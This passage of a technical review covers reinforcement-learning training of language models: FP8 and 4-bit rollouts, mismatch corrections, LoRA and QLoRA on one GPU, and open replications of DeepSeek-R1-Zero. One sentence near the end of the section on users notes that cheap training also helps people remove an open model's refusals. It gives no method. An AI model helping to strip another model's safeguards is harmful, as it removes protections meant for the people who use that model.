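### FP8 and 4-bit rollouts

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, adds FP8 rollouts to veRL to speed up generation. After every update, the framework divides the new weights into 128 by 128 blocks, scales each block to fit FP8's range, rounds it and loads the result into vLLM or SGLang. The output layer keeps its normal precision because rounding it would affect the token scores directly.

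Two Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics with completions of up to 20,000 tokens and one update per batch. The FP8 runs used truncated importance sampling (TIS) with a cap of 2.

| | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (MoE) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of generation | 10–20% | 30–50% |
| AIME 2024 accuracy, FP8 with TIS | about the same as BF16 | about the same as BF16 with TIS |
| AIME 2024 accuracy, FP8 without TIS | noticeably lower | not tested |

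The whole step speeds up less than generation does. If generation takes 70% of the time, making it 20% faster speeds up the step by 13%, and making it 50% faster speeds up the step by 30%. The largest gain in generation speed given in the report's abstract is 44%. On the MoE model, unlike the dense model, the mismatch grew during training with both BF16 and FP8. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the rollout engine and trainer using increasingly different experts. Quantizing the router increased the mismatch. Keeping the router in BF16 avoided this, and 32-bit precision improved little on BF16.

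A fixed cap may not suit a whole run if the mismatch changes. *AIS* (2026) found such changes with FP8 rollouts, so it mixes corrected and uncorrected weights in a proportion that depends on the current mismatch.

TIS seems to be less effective with 4-bit weights. Gu and colleagues trained three dense models with 4-bit rollouts and a BF16 trainer. Even with TIS, these models scored 2.4 to 7.9 points lower on mathematics than models trained with BF16 rollouts. In QaRL, the trainer instead computes token probabilities with the same 4-bit weights as the rollout engine. It still calculates gradients in higher precision and applies the updates to a BF16 copy of the weights.

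| Average mathematics score | BF16 | 4-bit rollouts, BF16 trainer | QaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.5 | 29.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (MoE) | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |

With QaRL, a training step for the MoE model was 1.3 times as fast as with BF16, compared with 1.4 times for 4-bit rollouts alone. QaRL was therefore slightly slower than 4-bit rollouts alone, but it recovered most of the accuracy. The compared runs also used different losses, so the accuracy gain may not come from the matching weights alone. Gu and colleagues found that long 4-bit completions tended to contain repetitive, garbled tokens, mostly in wrong answers. Their loss uses ratios for whole completions and limits the ratio on both sides for wrong answers, so that garbled passages can't dominate an update.

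Qiu and colleagues recommend storing the key-value cache in 8 bits as well, because long completions fill the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues left this out because they saw no meaningful speedup with vLLM.

### Nine remedies on three MoE models

Yu and colleagues compared nine remedies, including their own, calibrated importance sampling (CIS). CIS uses a cap that depends on the trainer's probability $p_t$ for the token:

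$$\min\big(k_t,\; 1 + \lambda(1 - p_t)\big)$$

With the default $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 2.15 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 1.23 for one with a probability of 0.9. A fixed cap, by contrast, mostly cuts the weights of tokens the model is unsure about, since their ratios vary most. KPop, another of the nine, masks tokens based on a KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities instead of the ratio.

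They trained each model on GSM8K with three random seeds and the same code. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Remedy | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
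| Seq-TIS | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Seq-MIS | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Most corrections helped a little. CIS scored highest on all three models, but on the smallest one it beat IcePop at only one of the positive values of $\lambda$ that Yu and colleagues tried. At the others, it scored between 32.5 and 34.1, slightly below IcePop. On the other two models, the best result was only 1.3 to 1.6 points higher than with no correction, and scores often varied by half a point or more between seeds. Correcting whole completions worked no better than masking single tokens, and FP16 made almost no difference.

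The choice of threshold mattered more than most choices of method, and a poorly chosen correction can be much worse than none. When Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 on the smallest model, the average score fell from 31.4 to 8.9. It fell to 6.0 when they used CIS but also raised the smallest weights.

The test provides less evidence about preventing collapse, because all three models improved even without a correction. GSM8K answers are also short, so the test doesn't show how the methods behave over thousands of tokens.

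Developers of very large MoE models seem to prefer masks and routing replay to TIS. In the technical reports that Pan read, Ant Group tried TIS for Ring-1T but did not keep it, and used KPop for the successor. NVIDIA used a mask for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and DeepSeek replayed the rollout engine's choice of experts for DeepSeek-V3.2. TIS was not listed in any report's final method. This evidence comes from a few teams' choices rather than controlled comparisons, but it is consistent with IcePop's good results in the smaller test.

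### What the frameworks switch on

The table shows the options that Pan found in mid-October 2026 (mid-September for OpenRLHF).

| Framework | TIS | MIS | Rollout routing replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `vllm_importance_sampling_correction` | `vllm_importance_sampling_mode` | – |
| veRL | `rollout_is` | `rollout_rs` | `enable_rollout_routing_replay` |
| OpenRLHF | `is_correction` | `is_correction_mask` | – |
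| NeMo-RL | `truncated_importance_sampling_ratio` | `seq_logprob_error_threshold`, `seq_mask_tis` | `router_replay` |
| ROLL | `tis`, `train_infer_correction` | `train_infer_filter` | `enable_rollout_routing_replay` |
| slime | `use_tis` | – | `use_rollout_routing_replay` |
| AReaL | – | `icepop`, `rejection_sampling` | `enable_router_replay` |

Pan records a default correction only for TRL, which uses TIS whenever vLLM generates the text. In the other frameworks, users apparently have to choose a correction themselves, so someone who moves a GRPO run from TRL to veRL may lose the correction without noticing. veRL has a separate setting for FP8 rollouts, and Qiu and colleagues strongly recommend using TIS with it.

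Many users may not know these options exist. Pan found six public requests for TIS or MIS and four for rollout routing replay, although several frameworks already had them. The mismatch was also the most common cause users named in reports of failed runs, appearing in 12 of 48.

Before choosing a cap or a mask, users can log the mismatch ratios without applying a correction. Swift reports their average, which should be close to 1 because the exact ratios average 1 when the recorded probabilities are those the rollout engine sampled from. If the average stays far from 1, the temperature may be wrong or tokens may have been altered, and reweighting would hide these problems without fixing them. Once a correction is on, Swift also reports the share of samples that the correction caps or masks.

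## Preference training on one GPU

Most of the experiments described so far used at least eight GPUs. On a single GPU, the trainer, the rollout engine and the reference model have to share memory. Full PPO training of a 7-billion-parameter model needs at least four A100s, so people with one GPU usually freeze the model's weights and train a small set of added matrices, called an adapter.

### LoRA and QLoRA

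LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For a matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The rank $r$ sets the size of the adapter, and $\alpha$ is a constant, often 32. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until the first update.

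QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each. Each weight takes one of 16 values, and small blocks of weights share a scale. The software converts a layer back to 16 bits when it needs that layer, which takes some time. The adapter stays at higher precision.

For the whole of Qwen2.5-7B, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 2.5 million adapter parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, a rank-32 adapter takes 1.3 GB. The table compares the three methods for a 7-billion-parameter model with a reference model:

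| | Full training | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own weights | 14 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Gradients and optimizer state, or the whole adapter | 98 GB | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
| Separate reference model | 14 GB | none | none |
| Total | 126 GB | 15.3 GB | 4.8 GB |

Actual memory use is higher because the trainer still has to keep activations to pass gradients back through the frozen layers. QLoRA also uses memory for the block scales and any layers left in 16 bits.

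LoRA saves much less time than memory. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full training, because the trainer no longer computes gradients for the large matrices. But generation takes as long as before. *QATFactory* (2026) timed a 16-bit GRPO run in which generation took 37.5 of the 41.8 seconds in each step. Cutting the remaining time by a third would shorten the step by less than 4%.

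### One base model for three jobs

In GRPO, as in DPO, the frozen base model can also serve as the reference model. With QLoRA, this reference model is the 4-bit version of the base.

GRPO also needs a rollout engine, which takes another 14 GB if it keeps its own 16-bit copy of the base. The base never changes, so the trainer only has to send the engine the adapter after each update. The adapter is about 160 MB for Qwen2.5-7B at rank 32. Hugging Face gives a size of about 50 MB for rank 32, perhaps assuming adapters on fewer matrices, and a transfer time of less than a millisecond. On a single GPU, the trainer doesn't need a network. vLLM (2026) describes an interface that passes weights between two programs through shared GPU memory.

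In Hugging Face's March 2026 survey, 13 of 16 libraries supported LoRA for reinforcement learning, at least in part. The survey's table lists ten that can send only the adapter instead of all the weights, although its text gives the number as eight. PipelineRL sent all the weights even with LoRA, and slime and TorchForge did not support LoRA. NeMo-RL supported LoRA for GRPO and DPO with its PyTorch trainer but not with Megatron.

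Unsloth goes further and lets the trainer and vLLM use the same copy of the base weights. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* illustrates the effect with 16 GB of weights on an 80 GB GPU:

| | Weights | Key-value cache | Activations, gradients and optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 32 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| One shared copy | 16 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB |
| Shared copy with Standby | 16 GB | 64 GB during generation | the same 64 GB during training |

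Standby, an optional mode, deletes the key-value cache after generation so that the trainer can use the space.

### Tools for small budgets

PEFT, a Hugging Face library, adds the adapters to a model and saves them as separate files. It was the most common LoRA implementation in the survey. The bitsandbytes library provides the 4-bit storage. Unsloth replaces parts of the model code with faster kernels that need less memory. In a TRL script, the user loads the model through Unsloth's `FastLanguageModel` class instead of the usual one and can set `load_in_4bit=True`, as Hugging Face explains. Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory are a layer above these libraries. Users name the model, data and training method in a configuration file, and the tool runs the training code.

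Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is for people who don't want to manage GPUs. The user writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer, while the company's servers generate text, compute gradients and update a LoRA adapter. The user chooses the data, the reward and the algorithm, but can train only the models the company hosts. LoRA suits such a service because one server can keep a single base model in memory alongside many customers' adapters. Tinker was the company's first product, according to Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, and came out in the same week as *LoRA Without Regret*. The company therefore had a commercial interest in showing that LoRA works well.

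### What Unsloth's memory figures measure

Unsloth says 5 GB of GPU memory is enough for reinforcement learning on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 GB for up to 17 billion. For QLoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model, Unsloth lists a maximum context of 32,000 tokens with 24 GB.

Unsloth reports its largest saving for Llama 3.1 8B with eight completions per prompt and a context of 20,000 tokens, which takes 54.3 GB of GPU memory compared with 510.8 GB for "standard implementations". Of the saving, 372 GB comes from recomputing activations or moving them to CPU memory. Another 68.5 GB comes from a loss calculation that avoids holding every token's scores for the whole vocabulary at once. For 160,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, a single 16-bit copy of those scores takes 41 GB. The remaining 16 GB matches the size of the second copy of the weights.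 But other trainers can also recompute activations or process the eight completions one at a time, so a well-configured run without Unsloth should need far less than 510.8 GB.

Unsloth's maximum context length also depends on the group size. On one H100, Standby increased it from 3,600 to 6,144 tokens for 16-bit LoRA on Qwen3-32B, but with only two completions per prompt. If the model solves a question half the time, rewards differ within only half the groups of two, compared with 99% of groups of eight.

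All of these are Unsloth's own measurements. Verma lists context lengths for Standby as measured results, but they match Unsloth's so closely that they are probably not independent. In Verma's separate memory figures, Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 18 GB in 4 bits and 62 GB in 16 bits, while full training of a model with only 1.7 billion parameters can take around 50 GB with the rollout engine on the same GPU.

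Verma also warns that bitsandbytes converts the 16-bit weights to 4 bits while loading them, so the 30-billion-parameter model temporarily needs about 80 GB of disk space and CPU memory. With some versions of vLLM, a QLoRA run can also load the model in 16 bits without any error. Users can detect this by checking how much memory is in use.

### Evidence that LoRA matches full training

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH and GSM8K, using a simple policy-gradient method with GRPO-style groups. With the best learning rate for each setting, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, even at rank 1. A larger test used Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a set of harder problems, with completions of up to 8,192 tokens. LoRA at every rank progressed almost identically to full training, and the AIME results were similar.

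The company attributes this to how little information the reward contains. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit per completion. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 completions each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Supervised fine-tuning provides information in every token, so a large dataset can exceed what a small adapter can store. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full training in supervised learning on programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA learned less and forgot less.

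Whether LoRA matches full training depends on the settings. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full training, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. Someone who adds LoRA to an existing script without raising the learning rate could wrongly conclude that the adapter is too small. The choice of which matrices get adapters also matters. In supervised training, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse at rank 256 than adapters on the feed-forward (MLP) matrices at rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH.

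Other groups have reported similar results. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full training in both supervised and reinforcement learning when there was little data, and that its best learning rate was again about 10 times higher than full training's. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full training of LLaMA-7B. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a TRL guide, explains how to repeat the original experiments.

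The review also cites the Tina models, which cost about $9 to train with LoRA. That figure covers only further training of an existing reasoning model. *Tina* (2025) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers.

LoRA may also protect skills that the reward doesn't measure. Verma tested a 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 with its reasoning mode on. It scored 45.8% before reinforcement learning, about 46.7% after QLoRA training and 22.2% after full training in 16 bits. These runs come from one author, and a lower learning rate might have prevented some of the drop after full training.

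### When higher ranks fail

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, got a very different result with the same Qwen3-8B base model. They used GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, with $\alpha = 32$ and the same learning rate at every rank:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

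Low-rank LoRA did as well as full training, which reached 77.3%, but runs at the two highest ranks collapsed. Larger batches also lowered accuracy. At rank 64, it fell from 73.1% with a batch size of 64 to 8.7% with 128, and a second seed gave almost the same result. Every run went through the data once, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. That explains part of the decline at rank 8, where the model still learned, but probably not the collapse at rank 64.

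A lack of capacity can't explain these failures, since the larger adapters failed and the smaller ones worked. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Thinking Machines Lab chose the best rate for each rank and saw no collapse. Kazakov and Javat used one rate for all ranks, and every method collapsed at a batch size of 64 if the rate stayed constant instead of falling during training. Their runs may therefore have been close to the limit of stability. They acknowledge that tuning the rate for each rank could move the point of collapse. A rank of about 8 to 32 is a practical starting point on one GPU, and it also saves memory.

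Kazakov and Javat also tested two other adapters. DoRA separates the size of each weight column from its direction and applies LoRA only to the direction, while QuanTA builds its update from several small tensors. Both reached 84.0% with the first seed, well above full training. Over three seeds, DoRA averaged 74.4%, QuanTA 75.1% and full training 73.2%, with standard deviations of 8 to 11 points, so neither adapter showed a clear advantage.

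On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8% and full training scored 19.1%. This comparison used only one seed, so the gap is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that results from mathematics apply everywhere. The choice of model made the largest difference. On the DeepMath problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored no more than 3.9% with any adapter.

### Adapters with 13 parameters

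Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an adapter can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses the update

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition of $W$, which picks out its most important directions. The matrices $P_i$ are random and fixed. Only the $u$ numbers $v_i$ change during training, and every layer can share them, so an adapter can have as few as one parameter. The table shows the average scores on six mathematics tests after GRPO training:

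| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training only 196 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model 87% of the improvement it got from full training, but gave the mathematics base model only 29%. A base model may need a larger update because it also has to learn how to present an answer.

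The best-known result, 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters, is less impressive than it looks. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scores 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in its results table, so the gain could be 15 points or only 3. The table also takes its scores for untrained and fully trained models from another team's paper. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and Llama needed more parameters than Qwen on GSM8K. Their results support the view that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has.

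Shrinking an adapter from rank-1 LoRA to 13 parameters saves only about 40 MB of memory, while the frozen model still takes 14 GB. Such tiny adapters are also harder to run. vLLM's LoRA code required a rank of at least 4, so Morris and colleagues merged each update into the full weights for generation and used truncated importance sampling to correct for the numerical differences.

### Does 4-bit training lower quality?

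*QeRL* (2025) combines LoRA with a base model in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. It reports training about 1.5 times as fast, with better accuracy than 16-bit LoRA or QLoRA and results close to full training. The proposed explanation is that rounding errors make the policy more random, so it explores more answers.

Verma planned to test this on an H100, but the version of vLLM in use converted NVFP4 weights back to 16 bits, so a 32-billion-parameter model took 64 GB instead of the expected 5 GB. (Even the 5 GB can't be right, since 32 billion weights take 16 GB at 4 bits each.) Verma instead compared QLoRA's 4-bit format with 16-bit LoRA. On AIME 2024 in reasoning mode, the 4-bit version averaged 52.5% over four seeds and the 16-bit version averaged 50.0%. An earlier comparison with one seed had put the 16-bit version 6.7 points ahead. The model had scored 47.5% before training,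 so the gains were only 5.0 and 2.5 points, and Verma considers the difference between them to be within noise. With gains this small, the similar scores are weak evidence about whether 4-bit storage slows learning.

*QATFactory* found that using NVFP4, a 4-bit format, during reinforcement learning made each step 1.23 times as fast but slightly lowered accuracy. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.8% on five mathematics tests after training with NVFP4, compared with 52.1% after training in 16 bits. Rounding the 16-bit model to 4 bits after training lowered its average to 48.1%. People who plan to run a model in 4 bits may therefore do better to train it with NVFP4.

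### Who uses these tools

The evidence on users comes mainly from individual projects. Students can start with free hardware. Unsloth used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a T4, an old 16 GB GPU that Google Colab offers for free, and completed 40 steps in 40 minutes. Academic researchers also use LoRA, though not always on modest hardware. Kazakov and Javat, both at a Turkish university, had a grant from NVIDIA and access to a European supercomputer.

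Developers working in less-served languages also benefit. *TUDUM* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B that reasons in Turkish. Its developers trained it first with rank-64 LoRA, using Unsloth and TRL, and then with a GRPO-style method that included a reward for keeping both the reasoning and the answer in Turkish. The project was small, but its first stage alone used four H200 GPUs.

Cheap runs also let people test more ideas. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 GRPO steps with each of 50 reward functions written by a language model, then ranked the functions. LoRA kept 97% of the weights frozen, and removing the adapter restored the original model for the next function. Academic safety researchers could use the same approach to compare what models learn from deliberately flawed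 rewards. Small firms are an obvious market for Tinker, but its launch isn't evidence that they use it. Cheap training also helps people who want to remove an open model's refusals.

### What one GPU still can't do

Long completions remain slow because LoRA doesn't speed up generation. At the speeds Hugging Face gives for a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, generating 500 batches of 512 completions takes 25 hours if each completion has 2,000 tokens and 16 days if each has 32,000. Long completions also need a lot of memory. In 16 bits, the key-value cache for a group of eight 32,000-token completions from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 34 GB.

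Large mixture-of-experts models don't fit on one GPU, because every expert has to be in memory. Quantized to 4 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B fits easily on one H100, but DeepSeek-V3 takes about 336 GB, more than four H100s can hold. LoRA is also more complicated for these models, since each expert needs its own adapter.

The hardest part of preference training on one GPU may be finding time to repeat runs. Verma's GRPO run with Qwen3-4B took about 28 hours for 300 steps on one H100, so comparing two methods with three seeds each would take a week. If scores had a standard deviation of 8 points across seeds, as in Kazakov and Javat's full-training runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 40 runs of each method, which would take three months in total on one H100.

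## Open replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek released R1-Zero together with R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone may use the weights under the MIT licence, but DeepSeek kept the training data private, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes. DeepSeek also withheld the fine-tuning code, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, says these gaps are why so many teams tried to reproduce the results. Each team had to choose a framework, collect problems with checkable answers and guess many of the settings.

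### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 base model using GRPO, without any supervised fine-tuning first. Training used two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between think tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while completions grew steadily longer.

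A later revision of the paper gives many of the training settings. DeepSeek generated 8,192 completions at a time, 16 for each question, and made 16 updates from them. Training took 10,400 updates in all. Accuracy and completion length both jumped at update 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

The revised text still leaves gaps. Its GRPO formula has one ratio for the whole completion, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek averaged the loss over tokens. The data figures are also inconsistent. With 32 questions per update, 10,400 updates use about 333,000 questions, which the paper describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies a dataset of about 208,000 questions, but the paper's list of reasoning data has only about 80,000.

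DeepSeek also used the R1-Zero method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, which then scored 47% on AIME 2024. Other teams could start from the same model and try to match that score.

### The main projects

The table lists AIME 2024 scores averaged over several attempts per question where projects published them. A dash means there is no comparable score.

| Project | Framework | Starting model | Algorithm | Training problems | AIME 2024 |
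|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen run | DeepSeek's own | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | not published | 47.0% |
| TinyZero | veRL | Qwen2.5-3B | PPO | Countdown puzzles | – |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | veRL | ten base models, 0.5B–32B | GRPO | about 8,000 for each model | 27.2% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | extended OpenRLHF | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–32B | PPO | 129,000 | 48.1% (32B) |
| DAPO | veRL | Qwen2.5-32B | modified GRPO | 17,000 | 50% |
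| Open-R1 | TRL | several | GRPO | mainly mathematics and code | – |
| DeepScaleR | veRL | distilled 1.5B reasoning model | GRPO | mathematics | – |

TinyZero, from UC Berkeley, was the cheapest. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes it as 300 lines of core code that reproduced R1-Zero's self-correction on minimal hardware. Hugging Face's Open-R1 set out to repeat all of DeepSeek's work, first training smaller models on R1's answers, then reproducing R1-Zero, and finally combining supervised and reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a competing project, trained partly on Open-R1's mathematics problems. DeepScaleR isn't strictly a replication of R1-Zero, because its starting model had already learned to reason from R1's answers.

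SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO generated 8,192 completions per round, the same number as DeepSeek. The DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero papers don't report how many GPUs this took. Verma says published runs with 32-billion-parameter models needed dozens of GPUs for two weeks, but doesn't name the runs.

### DAPO's plain GRPO run

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a replication that initially fell short. The team, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, first trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary GRPO in veRL. The trained model scored 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's run from the same starting model. The policy's entropy fell quickly, so its completions for some prompts became nearly identical. The rewards were also noisy. The team suspected DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

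To make rewards more reliable, the team used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer was an integer. For a problem whose answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, the model specified the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and changed the question to the value of $k + m + n$, which is 19. This avoids errors in comparing formulas. But AIME answers are also integers, so the training problems resemble the test more closely than an ordinary collection would. This complicates the comparison with DeepSeek's run.

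The team dropped the KL penalty and then made several changes to GRPO.

**Clip-higher.** With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.90 can rise all the way to 1, but one with probability 0.01 stops at 0.012. The limit therefore mostly holds back unlikely tokens, which may be the ones that start a new line of reasoning. DAPO uses separate lower and upper limits:

$$\text{clip}(\rho,\; 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{low}},\; 1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2, \quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

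With the higher upper limit, a token whose probability rose by the maximum allowed in every round would go from 0.01 to 0.10 in 10 rounds instead of 13. The lower limit stays the same because loosening it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. With clip-higher, entropy no longer collapsed.

DeepSeek may have avoided the problem by using a much larger $\varepsilon$. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives $\varepsilon = 10$ for R1's first reinforcement-learning stage and says that a lower value can remove the gradient of many tokens and hurt performance. It doesn't give the value for R1-Zero or the Qwen run. If those runs also used 10, DAPO's plain GRPO differed from DeepSeek's in an important setting.

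A group of answers that all receive the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal, and such groups become more common as the policy improves. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups. DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards these uniform groups and generates more until it has 512 prompts with mixed results. If 40% of groups are uniform, this takes about 850 prompts. Total training time hardly changed, because a synchronous framework already spends much of its time waiting for the longest completions, and the model needed fewer updates.

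Dynamic sampling also makes errors in the answer checker more harmful. If a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, one scoring error can make the group look mixed, so the framework keeps the group instead of discarding it.

**Overlong completions.** The team's original code penalized any completion that reached the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. The first change was to leave truncated completions out of the loss. The second was a penalty that increases gradually with the number of tokens $|y|$:

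$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ (16{,}384 - |y|)\,/\,4{,}096 & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The framework adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer with 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1.

The remaining change was to replace the completion mean with the token mean.

### What each change added

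The team added the changes one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per question:

| Setup | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% | – |
| + leave truncated completions out of the loss | 36% | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38% | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% | 3 |
| + token mean | 42% | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 8 |

The overall gain of 20 points is large, but the gain from each change is less certain. The paper reports one score for each setup and doesn't report how scores vary between training seeds. The test has only 30 questions, so one point equals about a third of a question. Each gain also depends on the order in which the changes were added, so dynamic sampling, which added eight points on top of the other changes, might have added more or less to plain GRPO.

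The token mean had the smallest measured gain, but it is the one TRL later made its default. The DAPO team valued it mainly for making training more stable and keeping completion length under better control.

DAPO passed the 47% score of DeepSeek's Qwen run with half as many updates. If that run used 512 completions per update, as R1-Zero did, its updates were the same size as DAPO's. However, this comparison leaves out the completions that DAPO's dynamic sampling generated and discarded.

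### Open-Reasoner-Zero kept the critic

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached almost the same score with PPO. It extended OpenRLHF so that generation and training could share GPUs, with models moved to CPU memory when not in use. PPO needed a lot of memory because a 32-billion-parameter critic adds about 512 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state.

The most important setting was $\lambda$, which controls how PPO computes advantages. PPO usually uses generalized advantage estimation:

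$$\hat{A}_t = r_t - V_t + \gamma\,\big(V_{t+1} + \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V_t$ is the critic's prediction at that token, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The trainer works backwards from the last token, after which $V$ and $\hat{A}$ are zero. With $\gamma = 1$ and a reward only at the last token, the reward has a weight of $\lambda^n$ in the advantage of a token $n$ positions earlier. If $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight 100 tokens before the end is 0.6%, so the advantages of earlier tokens depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions. If $\lambda = 1$, all but one of these predictions cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus $V_t$.

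Hu and colleagues found that training was stable with $\lambda = 1$ but slow and erratic with 0.95. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar result on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter MoE model: PPO did much worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly as well with 1. DeepSeek describes 0.95 as the default in most open-source PPO implementations, so someone who compared the two algorithms with default settings could wrongly conclude that the critic was the problem.

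Much of the rest of the recipe was simpler than DAPO's. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty and no reward for formatting. Each round had 64 completions for each of 128 prompts, followed by one policy update and 12 critic updates. After 1,100 rounds, Hu and colleagues trained for another 100 on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. They also found that training on the 7,500 MATH problems soon stopped improving the model, while training on a set of 57,000 problems continued to help.

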